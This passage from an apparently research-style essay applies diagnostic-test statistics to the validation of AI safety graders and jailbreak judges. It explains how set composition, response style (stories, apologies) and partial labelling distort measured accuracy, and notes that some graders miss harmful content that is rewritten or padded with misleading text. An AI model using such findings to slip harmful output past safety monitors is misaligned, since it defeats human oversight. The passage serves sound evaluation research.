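| Severe cases and healthy controls | 5 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% |
| Other two-gate designs | 37 | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) | 81% |
| Non-consecutive patients | 173 | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% |
| Data collected retrospectively | 106 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 83% |
| Difficult patients excluded | 85 | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) | 79% |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | 36 | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 74% |

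The estimate of 4.9 is the largest in the analysis and also the least certain. It comes from five studies in two meta-analyses whose results differ. Accuracy was greatly inflated for a blood test for one class of bacterial infection, but much less so for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The interval runs from a moderate underestimate of accuracy to an enormous overestimate, so 4.9 is too uncertain to treat as a typical figure or to divide a grader's results by. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it also includes effects much larger than the one Lijmer and colleagues found, so it is not evidence that healthy controls are harmless.

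The two analyses differ in precision partly because Lijmer and colleagues assumed that a design feature has the same effect on every test, while Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary from one meta-analysis to another, which widens the interval. Letting the effect vary is more realistic. A sample of severe cases inflates sensitivity more when the test does much better on severe cases than on mild ones, and there is no reason for that gap to be the same for a blood test and a questionnaire.

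Two results in the table fit the theory less well than the headline figure. Excluding difficult patients should raise accuracy, but the studies that did so reported slightly lower accuracy on average. Poor reporting may have blurred this comparison, since many papers gave few details about the patients they excluded. The other result comes from 17 studies that drew a random sample of eligible patients. Random sampling should be as good as including everyone, but these studies had a relative ratio of 1.7 (0.9 to 3.2). This may be due to chance or to differences between the studies that the regression did not capture. The designs were not randomly assigned to studies, so all the estimates could partly reflect such differences.

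The figure of 0.5 for referred patients shows that selection can also make tests look worse. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that patients who very probably have a disease may skip the test and go straight to further investigation, while those who very probably don't are never referred. That would remove easy cases from both classes, much like the invented set of subtle harms and borderline responses. They suggest that opposing effects also lie behind the figure for non-consecutive patients. Early studies may leave out complicated cases, which inflates accuracy, but a study may also leave out obvious cases because the reference standard is costly or invasive, which lowers accuracy.

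A later analysis of 705 studies in 49 meta-analyses modelled sensitivity and specificity together, so that opposite changes in the two would not cancel out. It found no statistically significant effect of two-gate designs or non-consecutive recruitment. The effects varied widely between meta-analyses, and the analysis concluded that their size and direction are hard to predict. The 218 and 487 evaluations in the two earlier analyses add up to 705, so this analysis appears to be a more careful reading of the same evidence, with little or no new data.

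For some tests, choosing clear-cut cases has no visible effect on accuracy. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* is a meta-analysis of a genetic test, and several of its studies included control patients whom nobody suspected of having the disease. Dropping the four studies that most clearly did this did not materially change the results. The remaining five gave a specificity of 99%, which easy controls could raise only slightly. Their sensitivity of 80% is much less certain, with an interval from 59% to 92%.

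*Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a draft chapter for the Cochrane handbook on reviewing diagnostic tests, still concludes that empirical evidence supports the existence of design-related bias. I agree, though much of that evidence comes from an overlapping group of researchers, and it is much weaker on how large the bias typically is. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on easy and hard cases, so including more easy cases inflates it whenever a test does better on them, but how much better has to be measured for each test.

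### Accuracy that changes with prevalence

In the arithmetic for balanced sets, sensitivity and specificity stayed the same when the share of harmful items changed. In real clinics, they often change with prevalence, because places with more disease also tend to have different kinds of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in about a third. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence.

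Some of the changes were large. In studies of a CT scan for blood clots in the lung, as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. Artificial ratios of cases to controls cannot explain the pattern, because the review excluded two-gate studies, in which researchers set the prevalence themselves.

The review found no consistent trend in sensitivity, but a much larger analysis of 6,909 studies did. In the quarter of studies where disease was most common, the odds of detecting a sick patient were 1.47 times as high as in the quarter where it was rarest, and the odds of clearing a healthy one were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity where disease was rarest would therefore have roughly 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity where it was most common.

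A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between two populations even when the disease is equally common in both. Usher-Smith and colleagues show this with a simulated disease that people have when some underlying quantity, such as blood sugar, is above a threshold. The test measures the quantity with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. In one simulated population, the quantity follows a single bell curve, which puts many people near the threshold. When 20% of this population has the disease, the test's sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 95%. In another population, also with 20% diseased, the sick and the healthy form two separate humps with few people in between. There, the sensitivity is 98% and the specificity is 99%.

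The two populations have the same prevalence but differ in how many people are hard to classify. A two-gate study that takes its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community can produce a sample that resembles the second population even when the real population resembles the first.

### The smear test

When accuracy differs between studies, the cause could be the patients, the equipment or the researchers. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, avoid some of this uncertainty by comparing groups within one study of 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test. All the women also had the reference standard, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Most were attending for routine screening, and the rest had come to a referral clinic because an earlier smear was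 abnormal.

| | Screening | Referral clinic | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 | 1,781 |
| Share with lesions or cancer | 5% | 62% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% | about 88% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% | about 90% |

The combined figures describe neither the clinic group nor the screening group. The overall sensitivity is close to the clinic group's because 285 of the 355 women with lesions or cancer were in that group, and the overall specificity is close to the screening group's because most of the healthy women were being screened. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, complains more generally that studies tend to report such weighted averages across broad populations, when a doctor needs to know how a test performs on a particular kind of patient.

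Evaluating a test on the wrong spectrum of patients can make it look better on one measure and worse on another. Someone who used the clinic's results to plan a screening programme would expect the test to miss 7% of women with lesions, when it misses 30%. If they applied the clinic's sensitivity and specificity to the prevalence among screened women, they would also expect only 12% of positive smears to be correct, when about 40% are.

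Part of the gap between the two settings came from how the smears were read rather than from the women themselves. In the routine readings, the readers knew each woman's clinical history. Two pathologists also reread every smear without that information and settled their disagreements. In these readings, the gap in specificity shrank from 34 points to 15, and the gap in sensitivity from 23 points to 14. Elie and Coste attribute the change to the readers' knowledge of the context, though using two pathologists may also have contributed.

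### Spectrum bias or spectrum effect

Researchers disagree about what to call this variation. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect", and Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer it, because variation between subgroups is inherent in how tests behave. The smear test's sensitivity really does differ between settings, whereas "bias" implies a badly run study.

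Elie and Coste use both terms. For them, a spectrum effect is any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients. It becomes a spectrum bias when it also changes the likelihood ratios, which determine how much a test result should change a doctor's estimate that the patient is ill:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

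In the routine readings, the positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 for screening and 2.3 for the referral clinic, so the setting caused a spectrum bias by this definition. Age affected sensitivity and specificity but had no significant independent effect on the likelihood ratios, so Elie and Coste count it as a spectrum effect only.

Elie and Coste's distinction between an effect and a bias depends partly on the size of the study. For any test that is better than chance, the two likelihood ratios determine sensitivity and specificity, so if either sensitivity or specificity differs between two groups, at least one likelihood ratio must differ too. When a study finds an effect without a bias, the difference in likelihood ratios was too small for it to detect, and a larger study might reclassify the effect as a bias.

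A more useful distinction is between a fact about a test and a mistake in reporting it. The invented grader's 95% sensitivity on blatant harms is a fact, but it becomes a bias when someone reports it as the grader's sensitivity in an evaluation where 40% of the harmful responses are subtle. On this view, a validation set of easy items is not biased as long as the paper describes the items and makes no claims about harder ones.

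These researchers use different names for the problem but largely agree on the remedy: reporting accuracy separately for each important subgroup. A reader can then reweight the results to match a different population. If 80% of the harmful responses in another evaluation were subtle, the invented grader's sensitivity there would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%. Mulherin and Miller note that sample size is the main limit on this approach. Among 100 harmful items with the typical mix, only 40 would be subtle, and the grader's 50% sensitivity on them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

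## How safety graders perform on clear and borderline responses

Few validations of safety graders report accuracy by subgroup, but several publish enough detail to calculate it. In these studies, graders make most of their mistakes on the small share of responses that are borderline, so overall accuracy depends heavily on how many of these the validation set contains.

### Four validation sets from 2024

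Many of the graders researchers use in 2026 go back to four projects from 2024, each of which built its own validation set. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a classifier to detect whether an attack got a model to do something harmful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote a rubric that a language model uses to score how much a response would help an attacker. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six graders to pick one for a public benchmark, and *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier trained to detect both harm and refusal.

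| Validation set | Items | Share harmful | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 602 | 45% | Majority of three people |
| StrongREJECT | 1,361 | 24% scored above zero | Median of five people on a five-point scale |
| JailbreakBench | 300 | 37% | Majority of three experts |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 before filtering | 17% in a companion set | Majority of three people |

The HarmBench share is inferred from results in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), which reused 596 of the HarmBench items. The WildGuard share assumes that the WildGuard paper swapped the harmful and benign counts for its companion set, XSTest-Resp. This seems likely because the paper lists 368 harmful responses and 78 benign ones, but only 271 that complied with the request at all.

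The HarmBench responses come from many models under many attacks. About two-thirds answer self-contained requests, and the rest answer "contextual" requests, which refer to an accompanying text, such as a profile of a voter to persuade. JailbreakBench collected 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and published a set of 300, using some of its own requests and others from HarmBench and an older collection called AdvBench. WildGuardTest uses synthetic prompts, some plain and some adversarial.

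Souly and colleagues ran 17 attacks on three models, but few worked. To get a more balanced set, they added Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its safety behaviour. The resulting set is a little like a two-gate study in medicine, because many of the harmful items probably came from a model that readily gives full answers, and most of the harmless ones from models trained to refuse.

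The developers also removed many ambiguous cases. Mazeika and colleagues dropped or rewrote "dual-intent" requests, such as one for an encryption function, which either a security developer or a ransomware author might want. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that leading models refused and that were specific enough for a person to judge the answers easily. A clear request can still get a borderline response, but these filters probably make such responses rarer. Three labellers judged each WildGuardTest item and could answer "unsure", and the developers removed any item on which no two labellers agreed.

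Many disputed items probably remained in WildGuardTest. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.72 for whether a response was a refusal but only 0.50 for whether it was harmful. Mazeika and colleagues instead used rules to settle many borderline cases. They count a failed attempt at the harmful task, such as buggy malware, as harmful, but not a vague answer or a mere discussion of the task.

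On the HarmBench set, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 93.2% of responses and GPT-4 on 88.4%. All six graders in that comparison did worse on contextual requests than on self-contained ones, by 3 to 6 percentage points. On the JailbreakBench set, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 78.3% of responses and Llama Guard on 72.0%. JailbreakBench instead uses a prompted Llama-3-70B, which did about as well as GPT-4.

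Graders from all four projects remain in use. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested the graders from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four graders and found that the HarmBench classifier agreed most closely with human labels. WildGuard is the grader or the comparison grader in several of the 2026 studies described earlier, including *MUSE*. The projects' validation sets appear less often, though Gao's study shows that HarmBench's is still in use.

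### How easy responses hide errors on hard ones

Souly and colleagues measured a grader's error as the average gap between its score and the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Their rubric had an error of 0.077 over all responses. The error was 0.039 on responses that people scored as completely harmless and 0.196 on those they scored above zero. People must have scored about 24% of the responses above zero, since 0.24 × 0.196 + 0.76 × 0.039 = 0.077.

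The same arithmetic gives the error each grader would have had if half the responses had scored above zero.

| Grader | All responses | Scored zero | Scored above zero | If half scored above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.077 | 0.039 | 0.196 | 0.12 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.090 | 0.04 | 0.239 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 0.197 | 0.019 | 0.761 | 0.39 |
| PAIR judge prompt | 0.205 | 0.20 | 0.224 | 0.21 |

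OpenAI's moderation filter had a slightly lower overall error than the PAIR prompt, which asks a language model how badly a response breaks safety guidelines. But the filter gave nearly everything a low score, which was correct for three-quarters of this set. If the set had equal numbers of harmless and harmful responses, the filter's error would be almost twice PAIR's.

The group scored above zero includes both fully and partly harmful responses, so these figures mix the effects of class and difficulty. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, come closer to isolating difficulty. They gave eight graders the same 1,040 responses to one attack, GCG, which adds machine-optimised text to a harmful request. One researcher labelled all the responses and found 48 successful attacks. The eight graders all agreed on 928 responses and split on the other 112,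 which contained 39 of the 48 successes.

The HarmBench classifier missed 21 successes and raised 6 false alarms, for an accuracy of 97.4%. A grader that gave every response the same verdict would have scored 95.4%. The published counts also limit how the classifier's 27 errors could be split between unanimous and contested responses. Llama Guard 3 missed only three successes, so the graders cannot have unanimously rejected more than three. The HarmBench classifier therefore made between one and seven errors on the 928 unanimous responses and between 20 and 26 on the 112 contested ones. Its accuracy was above 99% on the unanimous responses and only 77–82% on the contested ones.

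The invented grader performs very similarly. It correctly grades 98.9% of blatant harms and plain refusals, and 75% of the 1,200 subtle or borderline responses. Those 1,200 responses make up 12% of the population and account for 300 of the grader's 400 errors.

A researcher who validated the HarmBench classifier only on responses where several graders agreed would measure an accuracy of over 99%. Using only contested responses, where graders disagreed, would understate accuracy, because at least one grader must be wrong on each. OpenAI's moderation filter was right on 92% of all 1,040 responses but on only 29–35% of the contested ones.

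Some responses are borderline because people have not settled what counts as harm. In one example, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Scoring cutoffs matter most for responses like this. One judge in the study rated responses from 1 to 5, and its scores gave an attack success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 but 1.3% when only the top score counted.

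### The same content in a different style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether style alone could make a response harder to grade. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from the JailbreakBench set and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, a news report and a story, without changing the information. New human labels matched the original ones on at least 99% of responses in every style.

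Stories caused the most trouble.

| Grader | Harmful responses missed: original → story | Harmless responses flagged: original → story | Total flagged: original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 55 → 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 30 → 17 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 55 → 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 54 → 58 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed, rose from 0.12 to 0.36. Its accuracy fell by only 8 points because it also flagged fewer harmless responses as harmful. With the true harm rate fixed at 50%, its estimate of that rate fell from 55% to 39%. This grader would therefore rate a model that often answers in stories as considerably safer than one that gives the same information plainly.

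The other styles had smaller effects. News reports made the HarmBench classifier miss six more harmful responses but barely affected the other graders. Bullet points raised the accuracy of all four graders by one or two points, so a validation set with many bulleted responses would slightly overstate their accuracy.

Each class has only 50 responses, so differences of a few items could be due to chance. Chance could explain the differences in Llama Guard's results and perhaps WildGuard's five extra misses, but 12 extra misses on the same 50 responses are hard to explain that way.

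### Apologies as a clue

A validation set can also contain a clue that gives away the answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a set in which 80% of the safe responses include an apology. High agreement with the labels on that set could mean that a grader detects harm, or only that it detects apologies. If none of the harmful responses contained an apology, a rule that flagged every response without one would be 90% accurate on a balanced set.

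Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models as judges by asking them which of two responses was safer. In one test, the two responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, Command R tended to prefer the copy without the apology, and Command R Plus nearly always judged the two tied. In a more realistic test, adding an apology to every response from one of two competing models changed how often the judges preferred that model by up to 15 percentage points.

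The judges agreed with human labels 62–71% of the time, and those with higher agreement were not consistently harder to sway. A standard validation could therefore miss this weakness. The experiment is limited evidence about harm graders because it used models from 2024 and most harm graders judge one response at a time. Still, a response that apologises and then complies is obviously hard for any grader. Mazeika and colleagues included such responses in a screening test and found that many graders then in use could not reliably handle the test's unusual cases.

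### Partial refusals

Refusal graders have similar trouble with responses that refuse only in part. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied how system prompts change a model's willingness to refuse. Their grader, the small language model Llama-3.1-8B, sorted about 2.5 million responses into six classes without seeing the requests. One person then labelled 105 responses from three frontier models under the same conditions.

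| Human label | Responses | Judge agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 | 92% |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Asks for clarification | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 | 19% |
| Source isolation | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 105 | 72 | 69% |

"Safe help" means the model limits or declines an unsafe request but offers a safe alternative. "Source isolation" means it treats quoted text as material to analyse and ignores any instructions inside it. The person never used the sixth class, which covers responses that put higher-priority instructions first.

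The judge agreed with the person on 67 (90.5%) of the 74 responses that the person labelled as compliance, refusal or clarification, and on 68.6% of all 105 responses. Leaving out the responses that the person labelled as safe help or source isolation would have raised the reported agreement by 22 percentage points without any change to the judge.

Leaving out the two difficult classes would raise agreement less if the judge only had to decide whether a response is a refusal, which is all that much of the study requires. Gupta and Tanwisuth's description of the disagreements implies that the judge and the person agreed on this for 87–90% of all 105 responses and for 95% of the 74 outside those classes, a gain of between 4 and 8 points. The judge also labelled more responses as refusals than the person did, at least 25 against 21, mainly because it counted six safe-help responses as refusals.

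Some of the disagreement came from the person's labels. Gupta and Tanwisuth rechecked the 22 safe-help responses on which the person and the judge had disagreed, using an AI assistant to compare them with the written definitions. The "safe help" label fitted the definitions in 12 cases, had little support in seven, and depended on the original request in the other three. None of the four source-isolation labels fitted its definition. If the seven doubtful responses were really compliance, the judge would have recognised 5 of 20 safe-help responses, or 25%, which is still poor. Borderline items can therefore make a grader look worse than it is, because people also label them less reliably.

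One person labelled these 105 responses. Only 27 were safe help, so the 95% interval for the judge's 19% runs from about 8% to 37%. A much larger check also suggests that the judge is less reliable on safe help. The judge classified every response three times with differently worded instructions. All three verdicts agreed on 80% of the responses finally classified as compliance, but on only 48% of those classified as safe help and 33% of those classified as source isolation. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, but when verdicts on the same response differ, at least one must be wrong.

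### The same responses with different graders

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small language models on the same 596 HarmBench responses. People had labelled 270 (45%) of these responses harmful. The last column shows the harm rate that each grader's labels would have given.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 84% | 90% | 53% |
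| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 87% | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 99% | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 99% | 57% | 3% |

The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it overestimated harm. The prompted models had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65 and underestimated harm, two of them by a large margin. Qwen2.5-3B was barely more accurate than a grader that gives every response the same label, which would have scored 55%.

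The comparison favoured the classifier, because Mazeika and colleagues developed it to do well on this validation set. Gao also used small models with a single untuned prompt, and acknowledges that the wording may explain part of their low recall. GPT-4's 88.4% agreement on the original set suggests that a capable prompted model can do far better. Gao's results are a good reason to check a small model before using it as a grader, but they are weak evidence about the frontier models that many researchers now use.

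Gao and Eiras and colleagues also added text designed to mislead graders, which made some of them miss nearly every harmful response.

### One grader on several sets of responses

The HarmBench classifier has now faced enough different validation sets to show how much its results can vary.

| Responses | Share harmful | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench set (Gao) | 45% | 97% | 84% | 90% |
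| JailbreakBench sample (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 88% | 78% | 83% |
| JailbreakBench sample rewritten as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 64% | 86% | 75% |
| Responses to the GCG attack (Wan and colleagues) | 5% | 56% | 99% | 97% |

The classifier's accuracy was highest on the GCG responses, even though it missed the largest share of harmful responses there. Its accuracy was high mostly because 95% of the GCG responses were harmless. The share of harmful items cannot explain why sensitivity fell from 97% on the HarmBench set to 56% on the GCG responses, but the two sets also differed in their requests, responding models, attacks, labellers and definitions of harm, which could. Only the two JailbreakBench rows differ in a single factor, the style of the response.

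Changing the model being tested often also changes the mix of responses a grader has to judge. Wan and colleagues tested Llama-2 and Llama-3 with the same requests and the same attack, and the same person labelled the results. The HarmBench classifier missed 5 of 22 successful attacks on Llama-2 and 16 of 26 on Llama-3. Fourteen of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake reviews, so the kind of harmful response seems to matter more than which model produced it. The classifier therefore made the attack look less than half as successful on Llama-3 as on Llama-2 (1.9% against 4.4%), while the human labels showed a slightly higher success rate on Llama-3 (5.0% against 4.2%).

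*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that agreement between a GPT judge and people varied with the model that wrote the response, and was especially low for DeepSeek and Qwen3. That comparison does not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the kind of response it gave.

A grader's measured accuracy can also depend on the subject of the requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three graders on 600 labelled responses and found 89.0% agreement. The combination missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall, but 11.4% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology. Validating it only on cybersecurity items would therefore have given a sensitivity of 89%, compared with 67% using only biology items. The items in the two subjects may also have differed in which models responded and how difficult people found them to label.

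The evidence is mixed on whether attacks make graders less accurate. Souly and colleagues found that their own graders' scores stayed close to human scores on all 17 attacks they tried, including some that translate the request into a less widely used language. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit cited by Gao, found that judges became less accurate when the attacks, models and data changed. None of the studies here changed only the language of the responses.

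Removing easy items does not always lower a grader's accuracy. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used one validation set that included refusals and another that excluded them, so its responses were more ambiguous. StrongREJECT had higher accuracy on the set without refusals (93.0% against 89.5%) but a lower F1 score (85.0% against 89.8%). These figures imply that roughly half the responses were harmful in the set with refusals, and about 20–27% in the set without them. The larger share of harmless responses could have raised the accuracy even if the individual items were harder for StrongREJECT to grade.

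## What happens when people label mostly what the grader flagged

Doctors screen men for prostate cancer by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. They recommend a biopsy, which is needed to confirm the cancer, only when the reading is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Most cancers in men with low readings therefore go undiscovered and aren't counted as misses, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008) use PSA as their typical example of this bias in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A researcher who validates a grader mainly on the responses it flagged will overestimate its sensitivity for the same reason.

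Researchers biopsied 2,950 men with low readings (under 4) and found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%), according to California Healthline's *Common Prostate Cancer Diagnostic Test Does Not Detect Some Tumors, Study Finds*. In a large US prevention trial, doctors recommended a biopsy after seven years to every man not diagnosed with prostate cancer, whatever his reading. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen*, studied the trial's placebo group, in which 5,587 men had at least one biopsy. They found that a threshold of 4.1 had a sensitivity of only 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%. The trial admitted only men whose first reading was 3.0 or lower, which probably reduced the sensitivity, and a third of the men in the analysis never had a biopsy. But an earlier study of 6,691 volunteers, reported by PBS (2003), also concluded that the test missed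 82% of tumours in men under 60 and 65% in older men.

Doctors often have good reasons for verifying only some patients' test results. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for cancer that has spread. A surgeon can biopsy a spot that lights up on the scan, but has nothing to biopsy if no spot does. Other reference tests are too dangerous for patients who are probably healthy. Neither reason applies to graders, because a person can label an unflagged response in the same way as a flagged one. The obstacle is the work of reading thousands of refusals to find a few misses.

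In an extreme case, this kind of selection can make a useful test look worthless. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of the children with appendicitis and 95% of those without it, so it seemed uninformative. But surgeons rarely operated on children without this pain, so the study left out nearly all the children whose lack of pain correctly indicated a healthy appendix.

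### The invented evaluation, partly labelled

Suppose people label all 670 responses that the invented grader flagged and a random 20% of the 9,330 it did not flag. On average, the 1,866 unflagged responses they read will include 23 of the 115 misses.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 385 | 285 | 0 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 1,843 | 7,464 | 9,330 |

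Simply ignoring the unlabelled responses gives a sensitivity of 385 / (385 + 23) = 94%, when the true figure is 77%, and a specificity of 1,843 / (1,843 + 285) = 87%, when the true figure is 97%. Sensitivity is too high because the calculation includes all the correct flags but only a fifth of the misses, and specificity is too low because the calculation includes all the false alarms but only a fifth of the true negatives. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same two errors as the usual result of dropping unverified patients.

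The errors grow as people label fewer of the unflagged responses.

| Share of unflagged responses labelled | Naive sensitivity | Naive specificity | Naive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 87% | 94% | 94% |
| 20% | 94% | 87% | 88% |
| 5% | 99% | 62% | 74% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 24% | 63% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 57% |

In the last row, people labelled only responses that the grader had flagged. The labelled set therefore contains no false negatives or true negatives, so the grader's measured accuracy equals its precision.

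Precision is 57% in every row because people labelled every flagged response. The share of unflagged responses that are harmful also stays at 1.2%, as long as the labelled ones are a random sample of all unflagged responses. De Groot and colleagues point out that both figures can be biased if something besides the test result influences which cases get checked.

The diagnostic odds ratio does not change either. It was 108 in the full population, and in the partly labelled set it is (385 × 1,843) / (285 × 23) = 108. Labelling a fifth of the unflagged responses divides both the true negatives and the misses by five, which leaves the ratio the same. Studies that measure bias by comparing diagnostic odds ratios, as Lijmer and colleagues and Rutjes and colleagues did, can therefore miss this bias completely. Kappa happens to be 0.64 in both cases, so it does not reveal the bias either.

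### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*, showed how to repair the estimates. Their method uses the labelled responses to estimate how many of the unlabelled ones are harmful. The first step is to split the harmful responses into those the grader flagged and those it missed:

sensitivity = flagged and harmful / (flagged and harmful + unflagged and harmful)

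Each part is a product of two quantities that a researcher can estimate. Let q be the share of all responses that the grader flags, and let m be the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. Then

sensitivity = q × precision / (q × precision + (1 − q) × m)

specificity = (1 − q) × (1 − m) / ((1 − q) × (1 − m) + q × (1 − precision))

This is Bayes' rule, as *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) shows step by step. The grader flagged q = 6.7% of all 10,000 responses. Among the labelled responses, its precision is 385 / 670 = 57.5%, and the share of unflagged responses it should have flagged is m = 23 / 1,866 = 1.23%. So sensitivity is 0.0385 / (0.0385 + 0.0115) = 77% and specificity is 0.9215 / (0.9215 + 0.0285) = 97%, which match the true values.

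An easier way to do the same calculation is to count each label on an unflagged response five times, because people labelled one in five of those responses. The 23 misses become 115 and the 1,843 true negatives become 9,215, which restores the original table.

The correction also applies to validation sets that researchers balance by the grader's verdict. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports 88% sensitivity on such a set, but that figure holds for the full evaluation only if the grader flagged about half of all responses. Suppose it flagged 10%, and the 200 labelled responses were drawn at random from the flagged and unflagged groups. With 1 false alarm per 100 flagged responses and 13 misses per 100 unflagged ones, its sensitivity would be 0.099 / (0.099 + 0.117) = 46%. The 93% agreement does not reveal this difference. Wang and colleagues reweighted the *MUSE* validation set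 in the same way, using five groups instead of two.

### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that, among responses with the same grader verdict, whether a response gets labeled does not depend on whether it is really harmful. Choosing unflagged responses at random guarantees this, but choosing them by hand usually does not.

Suppose people chose their 1,866 unflagged responses by looking for suspicious ones, and found 60 misses instead of 23. The correction assumes these responses are typical, so the estimate would be 300 missed harmful responses and a sensitivity of 56%, which would make the grader look much worse than it is. If people instead skipped long or confusing responses and found only 10 misses, the corrected sensitivity would be 89%.

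A heart study shows how much can depend on this assumption. Alonzo reports data on 487 patients with chest pain who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease. Doctors then ordered the reference test, an X-ray of the arteries, for 50 of the 80 patients who tested positive but only 28 of the 407 who tested negative.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
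| Positive | 43 | 7 | 30 | 80 |
| Negative | 15 | 13 | 379 | 407 |

The naive sensitivity is 74%, and the corrected one is 24%. Of the 28, 15 were diseased, and the correction applies that 54% rate to everyone who tested negative, which may be far too high. De Groot and colleagues describe a similar study in which doctors used patients' histories and test results to decide whom to refer. If the doctors here also picked the negative patients who worried them most, disease was more common among the 28 than among the other 379, and the true sensitivity was higher than 24%.

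Researchers cannot test the assumption with the data they have, since the evidence against it would be in the missing labels. They can relax it if they recorded what influenced which items people labeled. If people were more likely to label long responses, for example, researchers can apply the correction separately to long and short ones. De Groot and colleagues also recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing label several times using everything known about the item. It then combines the results so that the final interval reflects the uncertainty about the missing labels.

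Alonzo describes a more cautious approach of calculating every result that the missing labels would allow. In the invented evaluation, if all 7,464 unread responses were harmless, sensitivity would be 94% and specificity 97%. If they were all harmful, the figures would be 5% and 87%. The naive estimates of 94% and 87% combine the sensitivity from the first case with the specificity from the second, so no set of labels could produce both. The naive estimates for the heart study are impossible in the same way.

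### When people find few misses

Even with a random sample, the correction can be very unstable, because it estimates the total number of misses from the few found in the sample. Cronin and Vickers illustrate this with 500 imaginary patients, of whom 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these 100 and confirm cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. The table shows how the corrected sensitivity changes with the number of cancers found among those 40. The last column does the same for the invented grader, with people reading every response it flagged and a random 200 of those it didn't.

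| Misses found | Imaginary scan, 40 checked | Invented grader, 200 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 62% |
| 4 | 63% | 67% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 77% | 80% |
| 1 | 87% | 89% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A random sample of 200 unflagged responses would contain two or three harmful ones on average. About one such sample in twelve would contain none, and the corrected estimate of sensitivity would then be 100%, even though the grader misses 23% of harmful responses.

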